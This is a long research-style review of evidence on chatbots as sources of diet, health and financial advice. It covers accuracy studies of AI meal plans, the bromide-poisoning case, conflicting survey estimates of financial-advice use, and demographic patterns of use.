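Researchers can check a meal plan more objectively than a general answer by adding up its calories and nutrients. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* did this for a large set of plans that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot produced for targets of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kilocalories a day. The plans almost always contained too little energy. Depending on the target, 62.9% to 94.3% of them missed it by more than 10%, and some fell short by over 500 kilocalories. Gemini did worst overall, although it came closest at the highest target.

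The researchers asked questions as an average user would, so these errors can appear without leading questions. A likely cause is that a chatbot can write a convincing menu without looking up each ingredient and adding up the calories. The user would see a sensible list of meals with the wrong daily calorie total.

The shortfall may not matter for an adult who eats somewhat more than the plan says, but it is more serious for teenagers because they are still growing. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, a Turkish study published in March 2026, examined three-day weight-loss plans that five chatbots produced for fictional 15-year-olds with overweight or obesity. The Star reports that the plans averaged about 700 kilocalories a day less than those of a dietitian on the research team, a difference of roughly one full meal. The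 researchers warned that following such plans long-term could put teenagers at risk of malnutrition and eating disorders.

The comparison depends partly on that one dietitian's judgement, and another might have set a lower target. But a gap of 700 kilocalories is large, and it is in the same direction as the error in the adult plans. The Turkish researchers also describe a more favourable systematic review. Most studies in it found ChatGPT's dietary advice satisfactory, and some found it as good as a dietitian's or better, but the review raised concerns about safety, missing nutrients and the needs of people with particular medical conditions.

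Chatbots also struggled with medical conditions in an earlier test. *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots*, published in December 2024, tested ten chatbots on two written cases on three consecutive days. Three dietitians judged whether the advice followed guidelines. For a 35-year-old man with obesity and no other illness, accuracy ranged from 21.1% for Copilot to 67.2% for ChatGPT 3.5. For a 65-year-old woman who also had diabetes, chronic kidney disease and muscle loss, no chatbot reached 50%.

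The second case is harder because the right diet for one illness can be wrong for another. For example, someone losing muscle may need more protein, but doctors often limit protein in kidney disease. Only half of ChatGPT 4.0's advice was reproducible over the three days, so a patient who asked again might have received a different diet. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

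Advice can also go wrong because the user leaves out an illness. The Star describes a man who followed a high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet for several weeks on the advice of a chatbot called Tomo. He had kidney stones, and only then did he recall that his doctor had told him to eat less animal protein. The chatbot told him to stop the diet after he mentioned this, but it had not asked about his medical history at the start. In the marathon audit, Claude asked a clarifying question first in two to four of the ten runs for each question.

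### Effects on diet and weight

There is much less evidence on whether chatbots improve what people eat. A study may seem to address this but test only the software. In *A Fine-Tuned Multimodal AI Chatbot for Dietary Health and Nutrition, Purrfessor* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues describe a chatbot they built, which has the persona of a cat professor and suggests recipes from photographs of food. Human evaluators gave its answers an average of 8.71 for correctness. Fifty-six percent of its responses contained minor inventions, such as a garnish that was not in the picture, but it identified the main foods correctly.

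Lu and colleagues evaluated ingredient recognition, recipes and answers, which don't show whether anyone cooked the recipes or ate better afterwards. They still concluded that their study underscores the potential of chatbots to "nudge informed health decision-making".

*Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a review of the clinical evidence, describes a study that followed 31 adults aged 45 to 75 as they used Paola, a virtual coach based on IBM's Watson software, for 12 weeks. Their diet, physical activity and body composition showed some early improvement, and 90% stayed to the end. About a quarter did not complete the first weekly check-in on their own, partly because of technical problems.

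The study was a small proof of concept, and people who volunteer for a 12-week health programme are often ready to change their habits anyway. Watson is older technology than the language models behind today's chatbots. The review found that most evaluations of diet chatbots and similar tools were small, short, non-randomised or focused on the technology. It rated the evidence for these tools as substantially weaker than the evidence for structured digital treatment programmes.

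Individual success stories have the same weakness. One New York Times reader, a 47-year-old teacher, lost 10 pounds in two months after asking Claude to plan her meals. She had recently been diagnosed with heart disease, had resolved to eat better and was following a diet her cardiologist recommended. Any of these could have led to the weight loss without Claude. But she had found meal planning a burden, so Claude may have made the diet easier to keep up.

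Stories of harm are just as hard to interpret. A dietitian told the newspaper about a patient with bloating and stomach pain who had many conversations with ChatGPT, then ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months. The patient lost a worrying amount of weight and some hair. People with stomach trouble also severely restrict their diets without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed.

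### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known case of harm is that of a 60-year-old American who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which his doctors described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

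404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reported that a man who had consulted ChatGPT about his diet arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, which comes from long exposure to bromide. The condition is rare now, but doctors once used bromide as a sedative. In the early 20th century, bromism was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

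The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether it recommended eating bromide, mentioned it as a substitute for chloride in some other use such as cleaning, or gave a warning that he ignored. When asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which users should not rely on its output as their only source of information, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

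The case shows that someone can follow what he believes to be a chatbot's dietary advice for months and become seriously ill. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. He might also have become ill without ChatGPT, since he already wanted to eliminate chloride and might have found bromide through a search engine. Published cases also tend to be unusual, so a teenager who eats 700 kilocalories too little each day is much less likely to appear in a medical journal, even if there are many more like her.

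## How many people ask chatbots about money, and what do they ask?

About one in seven American adults sought financial guidance from AI in the past year, and roughly a quarter have asked a chatbot a question about money. The lower figure comes from Gallup, which surveyed 5,075 members of its probability-based panel in March and April 2026 for Edward Jones, a financial advisory firm. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance from at least one source in the past year, and that 18% of those people had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. That works out to 13.5% of adults aged 21 and over, since Gallup did not survey younger adults.

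Some press coverage misstated which group the percentages describe. Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) identifies the right group in the article but not in the headline, and InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment* (2026) gives the 18% as a share of all US adults. Edward Jones sells advice from people, so it has an interest in a finding of low AI use, but Gallup drew the sample and published the results itself.

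### Estimates from 7% to 53%

The Financial Health Network, an American non-profit that studies household finances, found a lower share. *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, cites the network's *Financial Health Pulse 2025 U.S. Trends Report* (2025), which found that 7% of people had used a generative AI chatbot for financial advice, up from 3% in 2024. The network's survey took place about a year before Gallup's, so growth in use could explain much of the difference.

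In June 2026, NerdWallet, a website that compares financial products, reported that 26% of adults had used a chatbot "to find answers to personal finance questions". The Harris Poll surveyed 2,003 adults online for the company. *Data: Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice* (El Issa and Renter) reports that 49% of the users had asked a money question in the past week. That is about 13% of all adults in one week, nearly as many as Gallup found in a whole year. Harris's online respondents may use chatbots more than most people do. But NerdWallet's wording would also include asking what umbrella insurance is, which few people would call seeking guidance.

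The highest of these figures come from J.D. Power, a consumer research company. Its 51% for financial advice or information comes from a July 2025 survey of 4,000 people and covers the previous three months. J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* presents this as a share of all consumers, but it is almost certainly a share of AI users. Slides from the same survey show that only 51% of consumers used AI tools to find information or answer questions at all, yet 72% supposedly used them for banking and financial services, either daily or occasionally. The company must have asked only AI users the later questions, so about 51% of 51%, or 26%, of all consumers had asked AI about money.

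Two months later, J.D. Power asked another 4,000 people where they typically seek financial advice. *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reports that 14% named AI tools or chatbots, compared with 48% for friends or family, 26% for financial advisers and 25% for banks. The AI figure is lower than July's 26% because most of the people who had asked AI about money in that survey had done so only "a couple of times", and would be unlikely to name it as a usual source.

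| Survey | Fieldwork | What it counted | Published share | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Health Network | 2025 | Had used a generative AI chatbot for financial advice | 7% | 7% |
| Gallup–Edward Jones | 20 March–6 April 2026 | Sought financial guidance from AI tools in the past year | 18% of those who sought any guidance | 13–14% |
| J.D. Power | September 2025 | Typically seek financial advice from AI tools or chatbots | 14% | 14% |
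| NerdWallet | 23–24 June 2026 | Had ever used a chatbot to answer personal finance questions | 26% | 26% |
| J.D. Power | July 2025 | Used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months | 51%, probably of AI users | about 26% |

J.D. Power asked the three-month question again in March 2026 and got 53%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed*. A company press release in May, *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026), described the same percentage as a share of bank customers. If it was again a share of AI users, those users were hardly more likely to ask about money than eight months before, and any growth in the number of people asking came mainly from more people using AI.

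### Why the money figures are further apart

Even after these conversions, the highest estimate in the table is nearly four times the lowest. In the main health surveys, the highest was only about 1.4 times the lowest. Adding TD Bank's 55% and Credit Karma's 66% of generative AI users would widen the range.

One reason is that people disagree about what financial advice is. Asking what "annual percentage rate" means and asking how to invest an inheritance are both questions about money, but only the second is clearly a request for advice. Gallup's respondents could also choose "internet research", and some of the 73% of guidance-seekers who did may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

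The other reason is who runs the polls. Most of the main health polls used random samples, while most of the money figures come from companies that sell financial products or research, and these companies often don't make clear which group a percentage refers to. Gallup's estimate is the most credible for people who deliberately seek guidance, because it has a random sample, a stated period and a clear enough base for readers to convert the percentage to a different one. The estimate of a quarter for any money question is less certain because it relies on an online poll and on a J.D. Power figure whose base is inferred.

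Large public surveys have mostly not asked whether people use chatbots for advice about money. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveys household finances every year, and its *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* describes new questions about generative AI in the workplace, but not about money advice. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 2,861 investors conducted in the second half of 2024 by the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. It lists 11 sources of investment information, including radio programmes and message boards, but not AI.

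The foundation's main survey that year, of over 25,000 adults, asked about interest in AI advice but not about use. Twenty percent said they would want financial advice from AI, according to Investment Executive. The Georgetown Center for Retirement Initiatives' *Retirement Savers and AI Advice* notes that about a fifth of people saving for retirement answered "don't know". The foundation had measured use only in a smaller poll of 1,033 people, published in May 2024. The FINRA Foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024) reports that 5% named AI as a source they used when making financial decisions, compared with 12% for social media and 63% for financial professionals.

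The share of Americans who deliberately seek financial advice from AI appears to have roughly doubled each year since 2024, based on that 5%, the Financial Health Network's 3% and 7%, and Gallup's 13.5%. The questions differ too much for the rate to be exact.

### Britain and Canada

British estimates are even further apart. In April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts. Its *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Of those who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help. Altogether, 900 respondents (18%) had done at least one of these. The polling company set quotas for internet ability as well as age and region, which should have kept it from interviewing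 too many confident technology users.

Five months earlier, Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, had reported that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to budget, save or look up something about money, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025). Lloyds interviewed people by telephone and in person as well as online, according to Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money*, so the use of an online panel can't fully explain the figure.

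The Lloyds and FCA figures are hard to reconcile. The FCA found that 67% of consumers used AI for any purpose. If 56% of adults used it for money, that would be more than four in five AI users, but the FCA found that only 23% of AI users did so. Credit Connect's *Over 28m use AI to manage their money* (2025) reports that one in three used AI for money matters at least weekly. A third of 56% is about 19% of adults, slightly more than the FCA's figure for everyone who used AI for money at all. Looking up something about money could include reading an AI summary above search results, which may explain some of the gap. The FCA's figure is the safer estimate of how many people use AI to manage their finances, though its list of tasks probably missed some who had only asked a passing question.

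The figure can be much higher when a survey covers a narrower group. In July 2026, a second FCA survey questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. Four in five of the less experienced respondents had used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

In Canada, Gallup found that nearly seven in ten people had sought guidance, and 21% of those had used AI. That is between 14% and 15% of all adults, close to the American share. A J.D. Power study, as reported by Retail Banker International, found that 64% of Canadians had used AI tools in the past year, with 41% using AI to seek information about their personal finances. It is unclear whether the 41% is a share of all Canadians or of AI users. If the latter, about 26% of Canadians had done so, the same as the converted American figure.

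### The topics people name

Saving and credit were the most common topics in J.D. Power's July 2025 survey. The survey's percentages are probably shares of people who had asked AI about money, and respondents could name several topics.

| Topic asked about in the past three months (J.D. Power) | Share |
|---|---|
| Saving strategies | 45% |
| Credit scores or credit cards | 41% |
| Investing or the stock market | 36% |
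| Budgeting or managing expenses | 36% |
| General financial education | 36% |
| Cryptocurrency | 29% |
| Taxes or tax filing | 29% |
| Retirement planning | 22% |
| Loans or mortgages | 20% |

The top topics ranked in the same order in March 2026, with saving at 41%, credit at 37% and general education at 36%. In the Lloyds survey, more than half of the users asked about budgeting, saving or general financial education, while 39% asked about future planning such as pensions, 37% about investments and 26% about managing debt.

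Retirement and debt rank low on these lists partly because fewer people are dealing with them at any one time. The FCA avoided this problem by asking people which products they had shopped for and then whether they had used AI. Nearly half of the few who had sought debt advice had used it, compared with about one in five of those looking for a current account. The share was 29% for pensions and investments together, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*. The FCA suggests that AI appeals most where people would traditionally look for an expert, and mistakes in those decisions can be expensive.

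### What people type

Conversation records help check what people say in surveys. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India from August to October 2025. A data company, MeasureProtocol, had recruited volunteers and paid them for their records, which contained about 1.5 million prompts.

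People often ask about several unrelated things in one chat, so the researchers used software to split longer chats into single-topic segments, starting a new one when two consecutive prompts shared no unusual words. They then labelled about 5,800 segments by hand and used most of them to train a language model to recognise conversations about finance. On the rest, the model's labels matched the human ones 96.5% of the time. The final count included a segment only if it also mentioned at least one of some 2,700 financial products or services, such as the S&P 500 index of American shares.

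In the three months, 50.0% of the American participants and 44.3% of the Indian participants had at least one such conversation. These conversations made up 5.1% of American segments and 6.3% of Indian ones. OpenAI reports a similar share for health care, just over 5% of ChatGPT messages, though messages and segments are different units. The Americans who discussed money averaged about 12 segments each on the subject, or roughly one a week.

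The share of users is less certain than the share of segments, because one misclassified segment is enough to count someone as a finance user. The average American participant had 117 segments. If the software wrongly labeled three in every thousand segments as financial, a person with 117 segments who never mentioned money would still have a 30% chance of being counted.

The 50% is also a share of people who already used chatbots. If 55% of adults had recently used an AI tool, as Consumer Reports estimates, it would be about 27% of all adults, close to the 26% from NerdWallet and J.D. Power. But the participants were very different from the general population. In the American group, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of all adults, and 52% had household incomes under $50,000, compared with 30%. Women made up 58%. The Indian group was 77% male, and 89% were aged 18 to 34, compared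 with 41% of Indian adults. The researchers argue that AI users, who are also younger, are a fairer comparison than the whole population. That is reasonable, but they don't measure how much their participants differ from other AI users, and people who sell their chat histories may have more pressing questions about money than most.

### Information, recommendations and delegation

Bilal and colleagues also used a second model to sort the finance segments into 12 kinds of request, and grouped 11 of these into three levels. The lowest level, "inform", covers requests for a fact or an explanation. The next, "shape", covers requests for analysis or advice that could influence a choice. The highest, "act", covers requests for the AI to carry something out, such as a payment. A segment could count at more than one level, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

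| Level | Share of US finance segments | Share of Indian finance segments | Share of all US participants | Share of all Indian participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The middle level is much broader than asking for a recommendation. Its largest category in both countries was solving problems, such as a double charge, and the level also included working out the tax on a salary. The category closest to a recommendation, with questions such as "Best mortgage for me?", accounted for 14.4% of American finance segments and 17.7% of Indian ones, and 22.6% of American participants had asked such a question. Applying the Consumer Reports figure again gives about 12% of American adults, close to Gallup's 13.5%. However, the two estimates may be close partly by luck, because the model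 that sorted the requests was considerably less accurate than the first one, scoring about 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels.

British users report similar behaviour. Of those who used AI for personal finance tasks in the FCA survey, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information, and 61% had it suggest what they should do. Fourteen percent said they gave AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is more than one would expect from the American records, though this access may not include permission to spend money.

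Almost nobody in the conversation records delegated a decision. About 45 American segments (0.3%) involved delegation, and nearly all of those were instructions about budgeting or tracking spending. The share of requests to choose a product and then buy it rounded to zero in both countries. But few people in 2025 had a chatbot that could move money for them, so we can't tell from the records how many would have let it.

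The topics in the records also differ from those in surveys. Americans' most common topic was banking and credit, which appeared in 33.6% of finance segments, followed by payments and transfers (24.8%), investments (24.6%), public benefits (13.8%), tax (11.1%) and insurance (7.5%). Indians asked more about investments (34.8%) and much less about public benefits (3.4%). Budgeting appeared in 3.6% of American finance segments, and about a fifth of the Americans who discussed money mentioned it, compared with 36% in J.D. Power's survey. The method may have missed some conversations about budgeting, since a person can ask how to spend less on groceries without naming any financial product.

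Surveys also miss some topics. About 38% of the Americans who discussed money with a chatbot had asked about public benefits, a category that includes housing support, student aid and food assistance. J.D. Power's list gave people who had asked about food assistance little to choose except "other", which 2% of respondents picked.

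## Which groups use chatbots for health and money questions?

Chatbots seem to mostly help people who already have other good sources of advice, but people also seem to use them in place of care they can't get. Americans who ask chatbots about health or money are, on average, younger and better off than those who don't. However, KFF found that uninsured adults turn to AI for mental health advice about twice as often as insured adults. More education and income make people more likely to use chatbots at all, and lacking a regular doctor probably increases use independently of both.

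### Health questions

The table shows the share of each group that uses a chatbot for at least one of the eight health reasons in Pew's June 2026 survey, according to Kikuchi and colleagues.

| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| All adults | 34% |
| Ages 18–29 | 44% |
| Ages 30–49 | 40% |
| Ages 50–64 | 32% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% |
| College graduates | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
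| High school or less | 23% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 60% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 45% |
| More concerned than excited | 21% |

The groups that use chatbots for health and money questions are similar to those that use chatbots in general, and the age patterns are almost the same. In a February survey reported by Gottfried and colleagues, Pew asked the same people whether they used chatbots and whether they used them for medical advice. Dividing the share who use them for medical advice by the share who use them at all gives the proportion of chatbot users in each age group who ask for medical advice.

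| Age | Use chatbots | Use them for medical advice | Medical users as a share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 27% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 17% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 11% | 48% |

Among chatbot users, older people are at least as likely as younger people to ask for medical advice, perhaps because they have more illnesses to ask about. But about 30% of users under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support, compared with about 9% of those aged 65 and over.

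The heaviest users for health may be people in their 30s and 40s rather than younger adults. KFF found in a May 2026 poll that adults aged 30 to 49 lean more towards AI and those under 30 more towards social media. YouGov found that 11% of millennials turn to AI first for health information, compared with 8% of Gen Z and 5% of baby boomers and older people.

In Pew's June survey, chatbot use varied more with people's attitudes to AI than with any demographic characteristic. It is hard to tell whether attitudes affect use or use affects attitudes, since someone who gets a useful answer may start to feel better about AI. Attitudes can't explain the age gap in use, because young adults are the most pessimistic about AI. In February, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over.

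### Money questions

Use of AI for financial guidance also falls with age. In the Gallup survey for Edward Jones, about a quarter of Gen Z and millennial adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI, compared with 16% of Gen X and 7% of baby boomers, according to an Associated Press report in The Commercial Record. By the usual definitions, millennials were about 30 to 45 years old at the time, Gen X 46 to 61 and baby boomers 62 to 80.

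Use of professional advisers, by contrast, rose with age. Of the Gen Z adults who sought guidance, 14% had gone to one, compared with 21% of millennials, 34% of Gen X and 55% of baby boomers. Young people may therefore ask chatbots both because they can't afford an adviser and because they are used to the technology.

Chatbot use fell more steeply with age in the Financial Health Network's 2025 survey. Walster and Waters report that 14% of people aged 18 to 25 and 11% of those aged 26 to 35 had used a chatbot for financial advice, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Nine percent of upper-income people had done so, compared with 5% to 6% of those in other income groups.

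However, use hardly differed between households that the network classed as financially healthy, coping and vulnerable. This is surprising because financially healthy households usually have higher incomes, and people with higher incomes used chatbots more. Vulnerable households may be younger, which would raise their use enough to offset their lower incomes, or money trouble itself may lead people to ask chatbots for advice. Walster and Waters looked at one characteristic at a time, so their figures can't separate these two effects.

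### The uninsured

Pew's and KFF's results conflict less than they seem to. KFF's poll of February and March 2026 found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. Use for physical health did not differ by insurance, and most of Pew's eight reasons concern physical health.

*AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, an article by the policy organisation Texas 2036, combines the two kinds of advice and reports use by 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults. Since the figure for all adults was 32%, the uninsured must have made up about a ninth of the weighted sample, or roughly 150 people. The margin of error for a group that small is about eight or nine points, so chance could explain most of the nine-point gap. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 16-point gap in use for mental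 health.

Surveys also disagree about whether use varies with income and education. In KFF's May poll, about three in ten adults at every level of income and education used AI for health at least monthly, although the poll's summary describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education. According to HIT Consultant, Rock Health found no meaningful differences by income or education. Burke-Garcia reports that NORC found in October 2025 that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to have tried AI for health. NORC's finding agrees with Pew's.

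Part of the disagreement probably arises because Pew counts occasional users, while KFF's monthly figure leaves them out. If better-off people are more likely to be occasional users, Pew would find a larger income gap than KFF. Rock Health also counts occasional users, so this difference can't explain its result, but the poorer people in its online sample may be unusually comfortable with technology.

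### How age can create a false income gap

Age could create a misleading difference in chatbot use between income or insurance groups, because young adults are more likely both to use chatbots and to be uninsured or have low incomes. The invented figures below illustrate this for a town where half of adults under 40 and a fifth of older adults ask chatbots about health, whatever their income.

| | Lower income | Higher income |
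|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 300 of 600 ask (50%) | 150 of 300 ask (50%) |
| 40 and over | 80 of 400 ask (20%) | 140 of 700 ask (20%) |
| Everyone | 380 of 1,000 ask (38%) | 290 of 1,000 ask (29%) |

Within each age group, income makes no difference to chatbot use. The bottom row shows higher use among poorer people only because the poorer group contains twice as many young people.

Income and education groups differ far too little in age to explain the gaps Pew found between them. Use differs by 27 points between the youngest and oldest groups. For age alone to create the 20-point gap between upper and lower incomes, the share of people under 30 would have to be about 74 points higher in the upper-income group, and the share over 65 about 74 points lower. The 21-point education gap would require an even larger age difference.

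Age explains more of the insurance gap, but still not most of it. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for mental health, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. If a third of uninsured adults are under 30, half are 30 to 49 and the rest are older, age differences alone would lead to use by about 20% of uninsured adults and 15% to 16% of insured adults. That difference of 4 to 5 points is about a quarter of the 16-point gap. Even if every uninsured adult were under 30, the expected figure for them would be 28%, slightly below the 30% that KFF found.

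### Studies that adjust for several characteristics at once

Multivariable adjustment separates these influences better. It uses a statistical model to estimate the link between one characteristic and chatbot use among people who are alike on the others. *Association of Primary Care Access with Health-Related ChatGPT Use* (Ayo-Ajibola, Julien and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a survey of 2,406 American volunteers from mid-2023. Among those with a usual source of primary care, such as a family doctor, 18.4% had used ChatGPT for health information in the previous six months, compared with 25.5% of those without one, a group that included people who relied on emergency departments.

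Studies like this usually report an odds ratio. The odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Here the unadjusted ratio works out as

$$\frac{0.184/0.816}{0.255/0.745} = \frac{0.225}{0.342} = 0.66$$

The ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) after adjusting for age, race, language, income, education, health and skill at using online health information. If 25.5% of people without a regular doctor used ChatGPT, that ratio would mean that about 16% of otherwise similar people with a regular doctor used it. The link remained after adjusting for age and income, whereas in the imaginary town it would have disappeared.

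There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 11% of the people invited took part, and all of them had joined a register of volunteers for medical research. The paper also reports that 1,345 participants had a usual source of care, but its income figures for that group add up to 1,096. College graduates in this sample had lower odds of using ChatGPT than people with no college education, the reverse of Pew's pattern three years later. *Access before literacy*, a commentary on chatbots in poorer communities, cites the same team's research as evidence that users have lower incomes and less education than non-users. Pew's random sample is a much better guide to how the two groups differ today.

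*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over from an opt-in panel. After adjustment, people with graduate degrees had 2.57 times the odds of using ChatGPT for medical information compared with people with a high school education or less. But people with inadequate health literacy, who have trouble understanding medical information, also had 2.36 times the odds of people with adequate literacy.

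ChatGPT use was also more common among people who had been uninsured for some or all of the past year (76%) than among those insured throughout (61%). The odds ratio was 1.95 before adjustment and 2.03 after, so age and education don't seem to explain the difference. However, only 86 people had been uninsured, and the adjusted interval of 0.93 to 4.87 just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

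These two studies don't support Pew's finding that Asian Americans are the most likely to ask. Asian participants in Reading Turchioe and colleagues' study had lower odds than White participants, and so did non-White participants in Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues' survey. But neither sample was random, and Reading Turchioe and colleagues' included only 38 Asian participants. Pew's figures are therefore still the better estimate, though they don't show how much of the racial difference comes from age, education or income.

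### Advantage and need together

Cost matters to some poorer users. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of at least $180,000 (Raynes and Maese). In KFF's poll, 32% of users with incomes under $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI.

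Lower-income adults are more likely than upper-income adults to use chatbots for health because of cost, but they use them less overall because far fewer do so for other reasons. If a third of the 28% of lower-income adults who use chatbots for health do so because of cost, that is about 9% of all lower-income adults, which leaves about 19% who have other reasons. Among upper-income adults, 48% use chatbots for health. If 2% of those users do so because of cost, that is about 1% of all upper-income adults, which leaves about 47%. These estimates are rough because they combine surveys with different income bands, and some people who mention cost would probably have asked a chatbot anyway.

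Social media is also free and easy to reach, and poorer adults are more likely to use it for health information. KFF found that 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less did so at least monthly, compared with 31% of adults overall. Pew Research Center's October 2025 survey also found that getting health information from social media was more common among lower-income and uninsured people. Chatbot use doesn't show the same tilt towards poorer adults, probably because fewer of them have started using chatbots or feel confident doing so. This suggests that lack of care is not the main reason people turn to free sources.

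Free access alone doesn't remove such differences. In an experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers offered one group of hospital patients a free chatbot before their consultations. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The higher use among employed patients can't have come from a lack of care, because all the patients were about to see a doctor. First-time visitors may have had more questions because the hospital was new to them.

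The few adjusted results on income from other countries also tend to show more use among people with higher incomes. Among 403 people in Saudi Arabia who used generative AI for health, those with higher incomes had higher odds of using it often, according to *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. That study included only users, so it doesn't show who starts using AI for health.

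### Older adults

In February 2025, 14% of Americans aged 50 and over had used AI to get health information, according to *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging. The poll surveyed a random sample of 2,883 people. The figure may overstate chatbot use because the question also covered voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri.

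Pew's June 2026 figures of 32% for ages 50 to 64 and 17% for ages 65 and over average to about a quarter of everyone 50 and over. Use has probably grown a lot in the 16 months between the surveys, though Pew's list of reasons may explain some of the difference. Both estimates are far below the 63% that Reading Turchioe and colleagues found. Their participants averaged 58 years old, and 93% went online more than once a day, so the 63% doesn't represent older Americans well.

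In the Michigan poll, 47% of those who had tried AI for health thought getting health information from a person was better, 26% thought the two were about the same and 10% preferred AI. People over 50 in fair or poor physical health, who might have the most to ask, were less interested in using AI day to day than healthier ones (29% against 36%) and more likely to doubt that they could spot its mistakes.

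### Gender, illness and caring for others

Men and women use chatbots at about the same rate overall, but more men use them daily, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), which reports on Pew's February survey. Most studies of chatbot use for health find little or no difference between men and women. In Reading Turchioe and colleagues' sample, 66% of men and 61% of women had used ChatGPT for medical information, and the odds were nearly equal after adjustment. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, a survey of 9,337 people in several countries, found somewhat higher odds among men, but the result was compatible with no difference. *LLMs for health* (2026) cites earlier studies in which women were less likely to use health chatbots and expected less benefit from them.

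Mental health is an exception, at least among young Americans. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 25.0% of female respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. The share was 27.7% among those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months. Young people who are struggling seem to turn to both doctors and chatbots.

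Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 735 adults in western Saudi Arabia for *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*. People with a chronic condition were slightly less likely to have used ChatGPT for health than people without one (61% against 67%, odds ratio 0.75). Adjustment reversed this result, with people with a chronic condition having higher odds of use than otherwise similar people (odds ratio 1.75).

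Age is the most likely reason for the reversal. Chronic conditions are more common among older people, and only 41% of participants aged 45 and over had used ChatGPT for health, compared with 82% of those aged 18 to 24. The adjusted interval, from 0.97 to 3.14, just includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the participants were volunteers recruited largely online. But Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where people in very good or excellent health had lower adjusted odds of using ChatGPT than those in worse health.

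People also ask chatbots questions on behalf of others. *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation* surveyed parents in Turkey whose children had speech and language disorders. Compared with parents whose children had never attended therapy, the adjusted odds of using ChatGPT were about four times as high for parents whose children attended occasionally and nearly three times as high for those whose children attended regularly. If parents used ChatGPT mainly to replace a therapist, we would expect the opposite. They may have used it to understand what the therapist told them or to find exercises for home.

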